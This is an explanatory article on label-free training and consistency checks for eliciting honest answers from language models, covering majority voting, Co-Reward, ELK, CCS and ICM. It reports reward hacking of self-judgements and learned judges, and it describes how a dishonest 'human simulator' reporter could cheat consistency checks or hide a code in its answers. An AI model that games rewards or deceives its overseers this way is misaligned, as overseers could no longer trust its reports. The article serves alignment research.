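The model proposed solutions and then separately judged whether each was correct. Around step 200 of training, it began to exploit its own judgements, and the share of correct rewards fell. That share then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate continued to rise. A version of the model trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. The base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts tested.

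This worked much better than rewarding low uncertainty, but He and colleagues didn't compare it with majority voting on the same puzzle. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, because a correct check shows whether the solution is right. A local consistency constraint is easy to check too, but passing it is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches, using tools to check answers so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

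### Letting a paraphrase vote

Zhang and colleagues changed where the pseudo-label comes from. In their method, first called Co-Reward, another model paraphrases each question, and the model being trained answers both wordings. The majority answer to each wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

Suppose the model answers 26 in 9 of 16 samples for the original wording of the primes question, and 25 in the other 7. For the paraphrase, 12 samples give 25 and 4 give 26. Ordinary voting would reward 26 for the original and 25 for the paraphrase, reinforcing the contradiction. Co-Reward swaps these targets, which pushes answers to the original towards 25 and answers to the paraphrase towards 26.

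The more lopsided vote then decides the result. In a simplified case where each small step changes the log-odds of both answers by the same amount, the original wording reaches an even split when the paraphrase still favours 25 by 70% to 30%. From then on, 25 wins both votes and training makes it more likely for both wordings, as in ordinary sharpening. In the same way, a misconception that is stronger in one wording could just as easily overturn a correct answer in the other.

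Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without paraphrases, where the pseudo-label comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. Christiano and colleagues used a similar averaged model to stabilise amplification. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on two problem sets, MATH and DAPO-14k.

| Source of the label | MATH training: MATH-500 | MATH training: GSM8K | DAPO training: MATH-500 | DAPO training: GSM8K |
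|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 78.6% | 91.7% |
| Vote on the paraphrase | 81.2% | 93.7% | 78.4% | 88.0% |
| Vote by the slow copy | 80.8% | 92.4% | 80.6% | 94.0% |
| Slow copy's vote on the paraphrase | 81.4% | 91.0% | 81.6% | 92.3% |

The paraphrase vote stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MATH questions may be easier to reword in varied ways. The slow copy was stable on both collections, even though it never compared different wordings. This suggests that delaying the feedback matters at least as much as changing the question.

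Some of the benefit on MATH came from having more wordings to train on. Ordinary voting on both the originals and the paraphrases reached 93.5% on GSM8K, almost the same as swapping the votes. On MATH-500, swapping the votes added one point.

Wang and colleagues' later comparison is less favourable to Co-Reward. Across 30 combinations of models and tests, ordinary majority voting did better in 23 and worse in two. Each method collapsed three times. Paraphrases give little protection against the worst outcome, because a model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every paraphrase.

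### Looking at the reasoning

Other methods reward agreement within the reasoning, which could allow a minority answer to win. CoVo, proposed in 2025, groups sampled solutions by their final answer, then checks whether each solution's intermediate steps point towards its own answer (consistency) or drift towards others (volatility). In the formula from He and colleagues, each solution is an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose direction depends on its volatility. The main part of the reward is the length of the group's average arrow, which is greatest when the solutions are all consistent and have similar volatility. If the question is how many primes there are below 100, five solutions that move steadily towards the correct answer, 25, could therefore receive a larger reward than seven that drift before reaching 26. But a model that always treats 91 as prime may move just as steadily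 towards 26.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a separate model, without human labels or correct answers, to find the first mistake in a solution. They insert a mark after each step and read the probabilities that a language model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" there. Suppose it gives three steps a 90%, 80% and 20% chance of being correct. The score for a first mistake at step 3 is the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.576, and the score for no mistake is the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144.

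One method scores several solutions together, because language models judge more reliably when they can see other examples. This causes its own form of collapse, since the joint score can be very high when every solution gets the same verdict, regardless of where the mistakes are. The method corrects the score to reduce this effect and adds a term that discourages premature certainty.

The resulting judge was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding first mistakes than the same language model judging each solution separately. When Gadetsky and colleagues used it as a reward, reward hacking still occurred, but it was rarer and milder than with a similar judge trained on human labels. One 1.5-billion-parameter model was 4% more accurate after training with this reward than after training on correct final answers. The judge was based on a 14-billion-parameter model, so this was partly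 a case of a larger model supervising a smaller one.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement over time to train a model that judges which of two responses is better. The pseudo-label for each pair combines the average of the model's current votes with the average of earlier pseudo-labels. Votes for the first response count as −1 and votes for the second as +1, so if five of eight current votes favour the first, the current average is −0.25. If the earlier pseudo-labels average +0.5, they outweigh the current votes and the new pseudo-label favours the second response. The model also gets a small bonus for written critiques that resemble its other critiques of the same pair.

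Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 71.7 for ordinary majority voting and 72.5 for reinforcement learning with human labels. Without the past labels, the score was 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's. However, Liang and colleagues used human labels to remove the easiest examples before training, so the method wasn't entirely label-free.

They also tested whether the verdict stays the same when the two responses swap places, which is a local consistency constraint. On one benchmark, the share of pairs that a smaller model judged correctly in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, compared with 71.4% after training on human labels. This shows that rewarding one kind of agreement can improve another, though the score also rises when the judge becomes more accurate.

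### Can other questions overrule the majority?

The sharpening argument may not fully apply to a reward for agreement between a question and its sub-questions. Suppose most samples say there are 26 primes below 100, while most say there are 15 below 50 and 10 between 50 and 100. A reward based on the sum of the sub-answers would go to 25, not 26. The theorem by He and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the reward always goes to the most common answer to the original question.

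If the model learns the sub-answers by majority vote, the sharpening argument still applies to each of them, and a habitual mistake such as counting 91 as a prime carries over into the total.

The constraint allows the same collapse as voting. A model that answers 0 to all three questions satisfies it, because 0 = 0 + 0, and the same is true at every split in a larger tree. A base question with an answer from outside the model, such as whether 2 is prime, prevents this. Dragonevskiy's training against a trader, which did compare different claims, had a similar problem without known facts to anchor it.

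It is not yet clear how much such an anchor would help. The five rewards tested by He and colleagues each used samples from a single question, and Zhang and colleagues changed only the question's wording. Shin and colleagues trained on combined sub-answers from different questions, but their method relied on labelled problems at the start and on combining rules from outside the model. A direct test would train the same model on the same questions separately with a majority-vote reward, a sub-question reward, and a sub-question reward with some known base answers. Training would need to continue well past 1,000 steps, by which point majority voting had collapsed even under its most stable settings.

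## Can consistency separate what a model believes from what people would say?

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and diet, but a bacterium causes many of them. Suppose a model had worked out the bacterial cause from medical records but still answered as a doctor of the time would have. Its answers could be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, it might give an 80% chance that stress is the main cause and a 20% chance that it isn't, and add that rest helps and antibiotics don't.

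AI safety researchers call a model a human simulator if it reports what a person would believe instead of what it has worked out itself. A human simulator can be as consistent as an honest model, because people's beliefs are also fairly consistent. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes an idealised case in which a person makes some observations, uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible state of the world is, and answers every question from that one probability distribution. Such answers are always coherent, so a perfect imitation of this person would pass every consistency check on probabilities, even if the person knew very little.

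Real people are less consistent, and their beliefs may conflict on hard enough questions. A doctor who blamed stress for ulcers might have struggled to explain why antibiotics had cured some patients. If a model that copies human beliefs contradicts itself on such questions and an honest model doesn't, a tester could tell them apart. But training that penalises contradictions might only teach the model to copy a more consistent doctor who still knows nothing about the bacterium. An honest model may also contradict itself, since models often fail to combine the parts of an answer even when they have learned each one.

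### Penalising stories that don't fit together

The usual way to get honest answers is to train a model on questions that people can answer confidently and hope it stays honest on harder ones. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano says he has mostly avoided this approach because he fears the model would learn to predict people's answers instead of answering honestly.

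In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the problem through an imaginary building where an AI system protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one, an honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone. A human simulator, which is a reporter that works out what someone watching the video would believe, answers that it is safe.

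People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand, and in those scenes both kinds of reporter give the same answers. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistakes.

As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising inconsistencies between scenes. Suppose the robber uses a screen in two nearly identical scenes, and the screen tears in only one of them. A reporter that mentions the screen only where it tears is probably describing what people can see.

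The signs of tampering can also be statistical. In their numerical example, the building's defences have a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond merely looks safe. But when the system repeatedly accesses a particular memory location, the chance of tampering rises to 49%. The predictor has learned this connection, while people can see the memory access but think it is harmless.

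After the memory access, the diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. A person who sees this thinks it equally likely that the defences worked or that something tampered with the camera. The human simulator copies that reasoning.

| Reporter | Chance of tampering | Chance the diamond is safe | Chance of both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 6% |

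The honest reporter reports both tampering and a successful defence about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events. The human simulator almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. Its answers imply that tampering prevents a successful defence, which makes no sense. A tester who collects answers from many scenes can notice this pattern without knowing what happened in any of them.

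A human simulator considers one scene at a time. To pass these checks, it would also have to consider other scenes, without knowing which ones the tester will choose. Christiano and his co-authors hoped that this would require so much computation that answering honestly would be the way to pass that took the least. The penalty is not meant to prove that answers are true.

Their objection is that a dishonest reporter could learn to play what they call the "look consistent game". It could start from the human simulator's answers, search for suspicious patterns, and change some answers to cancel them. To know which way to change them, it would have to find the errors in people's picture of the world. A model much smaller than the predictor could be enough to do this, without running the predictor many times. In their example, a model twice the size of the person's picture of the world finds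 the errors, while the predictor is a trillion times that size. Cheating would then take less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge into words.

Christiano and his colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks could determine the truth on their own. But they call this argument "very far from watertight" and say that some check might still give honesty a large advantage.

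The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later held a contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. Sam Marks proposed requiring similar answers about similar scenes. For example, in a series of robberies, the screen might go up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until by the tenth robbery it goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter would answer almost identically about the ninth and tenth robberies. A human simulator would answer that the diamond is missing in the ninth and safe in the tenth. Training could penalise such jumps, but this requires a way to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for instance, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect.

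Other entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task. A dishonest reporter could exploit this by using its answers to uncheckable questions as a code. Consistency constraints make that harder, since invented answers must fit together. But some questions have no connection to anything else the tester asks. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of what is happening on the dark side of the Moon, which a reporter could describe in any way without contradicting its other answers.

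### Making honesty pay for itself

Another proposal uses agreement to change which model is simplest. It assumes that training favours models with short descriptions, measured in bits. A human simulator may have a shorter description than an honest model, because a model that already predicts people's behaviour only has to look up what a person would say. An honest model needs a translator to turn its internal knowledge into language.

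Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) suggests a way to offset the bits needed to specify the translator. The model produces both an honest answer and a prediction of the person's answer, and the two must agree on questions that people get right. This requirement implies that people's words usually match the facts, so the model needs fewer extra bits to describe people. Suppose the translator takes 10,000 bits and the description of people takes a million. If the agreement requirement saves 10,000 of that million, the honest model takes no more bits than the human simulator. A later step would use more careful labels to favor honesty.

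In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, looks for ways a dishonest model could exploit the agreement requirement. For example, the model could keep imitating people and use the requirement to rule out contradictions in its picture of the world, so that specifying that picture takes fewer bits. It could also use the requirement to make one half of each training example predict the other half. Hubinger considers this probably fatal to the original version.

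Hubinger then tries applying the requirement to every possible input, not just the training data, but only to questions that people would understand. This allows what he calls the "rocks for brains" problem, where the model can describe people as understanding nothing, so that the requirement never applies. He calls this "basically fatal" too. Limiting the requirement to basic facts might help, if someone could define those without using the model's description of people.

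### Looking for truth inside the model

These proposals were theoretical. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a consistency constraint to the internal activations of real language models. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The hope is that they represent whether a statement is true even when the model gives a different answer.

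CCS works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for each version.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the final word.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, without using any correct answers.

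If the probe gives p₊ to the "Yes" version and p₋ to the "No" version, its loss is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)².

The first term is the negation check. The second rewards confidence, so that the probe can't pass by giving 0.5 to everything.

| "Yes" version | "No" version | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
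| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers choose the direction that gives better results, which requires a little outside information.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. CCS was 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly, and it stayed accurate when prompts encouraged the models to answer wrongly.

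In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. The probe outputs 1 and 0 when the question has the property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. Whether a typical person would say yes is also such a property, so a probe for it would score as well as a probe for the truth.

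A simple probe can detect only properties that the activations represent in a suitable form. In practice, the result depends on which of those properties stands out most. Farquhar and colleagues got CCS to detect irrelevant words they had added to the prompts, or whether an answer matched the opinion of a character in the prompt.

Laurito and colleagues responded in 2024 with a method that groups the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from its members, to reduce the influence of irrelevant features. Other researchers changed the search objective.

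### Labels that predict each other

One such method is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the search by Wen and colleagues for consistent, mutually predictable labels mentioned at the start. For a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other labels) − the number of contradictory pairs,

where P is the pretrained model's probability and α, usually 50 at first, sets the balance between the two parts.

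Their illustration has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label these true or false, but only four make exactly one claim in each opposing pair true. Two of those four favour either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code, so one pair's labels are a poor guide to the other's. In the remaining two, a single idea explains the labels in both pairs. The labelling that favours honesty and correct code is more natural for the model, so it scores highest.

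Trying every labelling of thousands of examples would take too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, preferring those with logical links to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the existing labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples involved and keep the best.
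5. Keep the change if it raises the score. If the score falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, but less often for large falls and as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2. Labelling takes two to four rounds per example on average.

The search keeps some harmful changes early on, which helps it escape from bad starting labels. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the finished labels or used the labels as examples in a prompt.

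| Task | ICM | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | Not tested |

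The blog task is the most interesting case for studying human simulators, because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test questions. A model that copied their guesses would do about as badly, so ICM must have found something else.

The researchers also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code.

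Removing the consistency rules made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search then almost always collapsed into giving every example the same label. Wen and his co-authors conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success and that the rules mainly prevent this collapse.

ICM also can't find a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. In one test, an invented reader preferred any poem containing the word "sun", and the model was asked only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can also find the wrong concept. If popular opinion stands out to the model more than truth does, labels based on popular opinion may be easier to predict from one another than labels based on truth.

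### Doubts about the results

TruthfulQA contrasts true answers with popular misconceptions, so it seems suited to testing this danger, but Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues suspect in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule gave away some of the answers. For each question, the rule put the correct answers in one group and the incorrect ones in another, and required all answers in a group to have the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. Several wrong answers name different cities, and the rule forces the method to label them all true or all false. They can't all be true, so the method can reject a misconception without recognising it as one.

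The blog result also looks less dramatic in tests by Shrivastava and colleagues. Wen and colleagues reported that the model scored about 65% without any examples, but it scored about 75% in these later tests, perhaps because of a different prompt. With correctly labelled examples, the same tests measured about 78%, so most of the model's ability was available without examples.

Simpler methods often worked nearly as well as ICM. On GSM8K and Alpaca, taking the model's first guesses, removing contradictions, and training on the result did almost as well. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within a point of using several correctly labeled examples. This suggests that much of the gain comes from showing the model what kind of answer the task requires.

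Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop. A probe they built around mutual predictability did about as well as CCS, so the objection by Farquhar and colleagues may apply to mutual predictability too.

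### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a model:

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

The negative of this quantity is the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the same model. The most coherent answers are therefore the ones with the shortest description. ICM's score is similar, except that each label depends on all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Under Qiu and colleagues' definitions, debate maximises coherence exactly.

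Penalising long descriptions is a standard form of regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting a few labelled examples too closely. The penalty depends on the prior, the probabilities someone uses before seeing the labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior available in practice. Under their theory, self-improvement should succeed when the pretrained model approximates that process well.

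That condition matters for human simulators, because pretrained models learn mostly from what people have written. A model trained only on medical texts from before 1980 might give an 80% chance that stress is the main cause of ulcers and, given that, a 95% chance that antibiotics don't help. Describing this pair of answers takes 0.4 bits. The model might also give only a 2% chance that a bacterium is the main cause and, given that, a 90% chance that antibiotics do help. Describing that pair takes 5.8 bits. Both pairs are consistent, but the wrong one has the shorter description.

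More questions could reverse this. Suppose the model also answers ten questions about patients' records, and each answer takes 1 bit if stress is the cause but only 0.2 bits if a bacterium is. The totals are then 10.4 bits for stress and 7.8 for the bacterium, so the bacterium now has the lower total. The reversal requires questions whose answers fit the popular belief badly, and a model that can recognise the poor fit. If the model instead predicts how a doctor of the time would explain away each record, the popular belief may still have the lower total.

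The main theorem also assumes some labelled examples. Qiu and his co-authors only conjecture about when methods that use no labels reach the same result. The definition requires the total to be the same regardless of the order of the questions, which is only roughly true of language models. The preliminary experiments fit the theory but don't directly compare pretrained coherence with other kinds of regularisation.

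### Stress tests

Most tests of these methods use data with roughly equal numbers of true and false examples and no feature that stands out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder datasets. It uses Llama 3.1 models without further training to test CCS, several other probes, and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. It also tests easy-to-hard methods, which learn from correct labels on simple questions.

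The test that came closest to a human simulator used pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and his colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is a more prominent feature for the model than punctuation or grammar.

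Another test used politicians' statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked which statements were true, every method except a group of probes that voted together sorted them mainly by politics. Besides voting, Canavan and colleagues tried training a single probe on the CCS loss and labelled easy questions at the same time. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably.

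The methods also did poorly when trained on unbalanced data. The researchers trained them on sets that were 99% or 100% safe computer commands, then tested whether they could tell safe commands from malicious ones. The score was how often a method ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. No method trained on these sets scored above 75%. A probe trained only on easy labelled questions scored 87% with the 70-billion-parameter model but 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

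The third challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that are neither true nor false. Ideally, a method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. All the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, including some that judged the mathematics well.

Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct labels. They warn that someone using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people can't detect would have no labels to check it against, and might not learn that it had failed until the damage was done.
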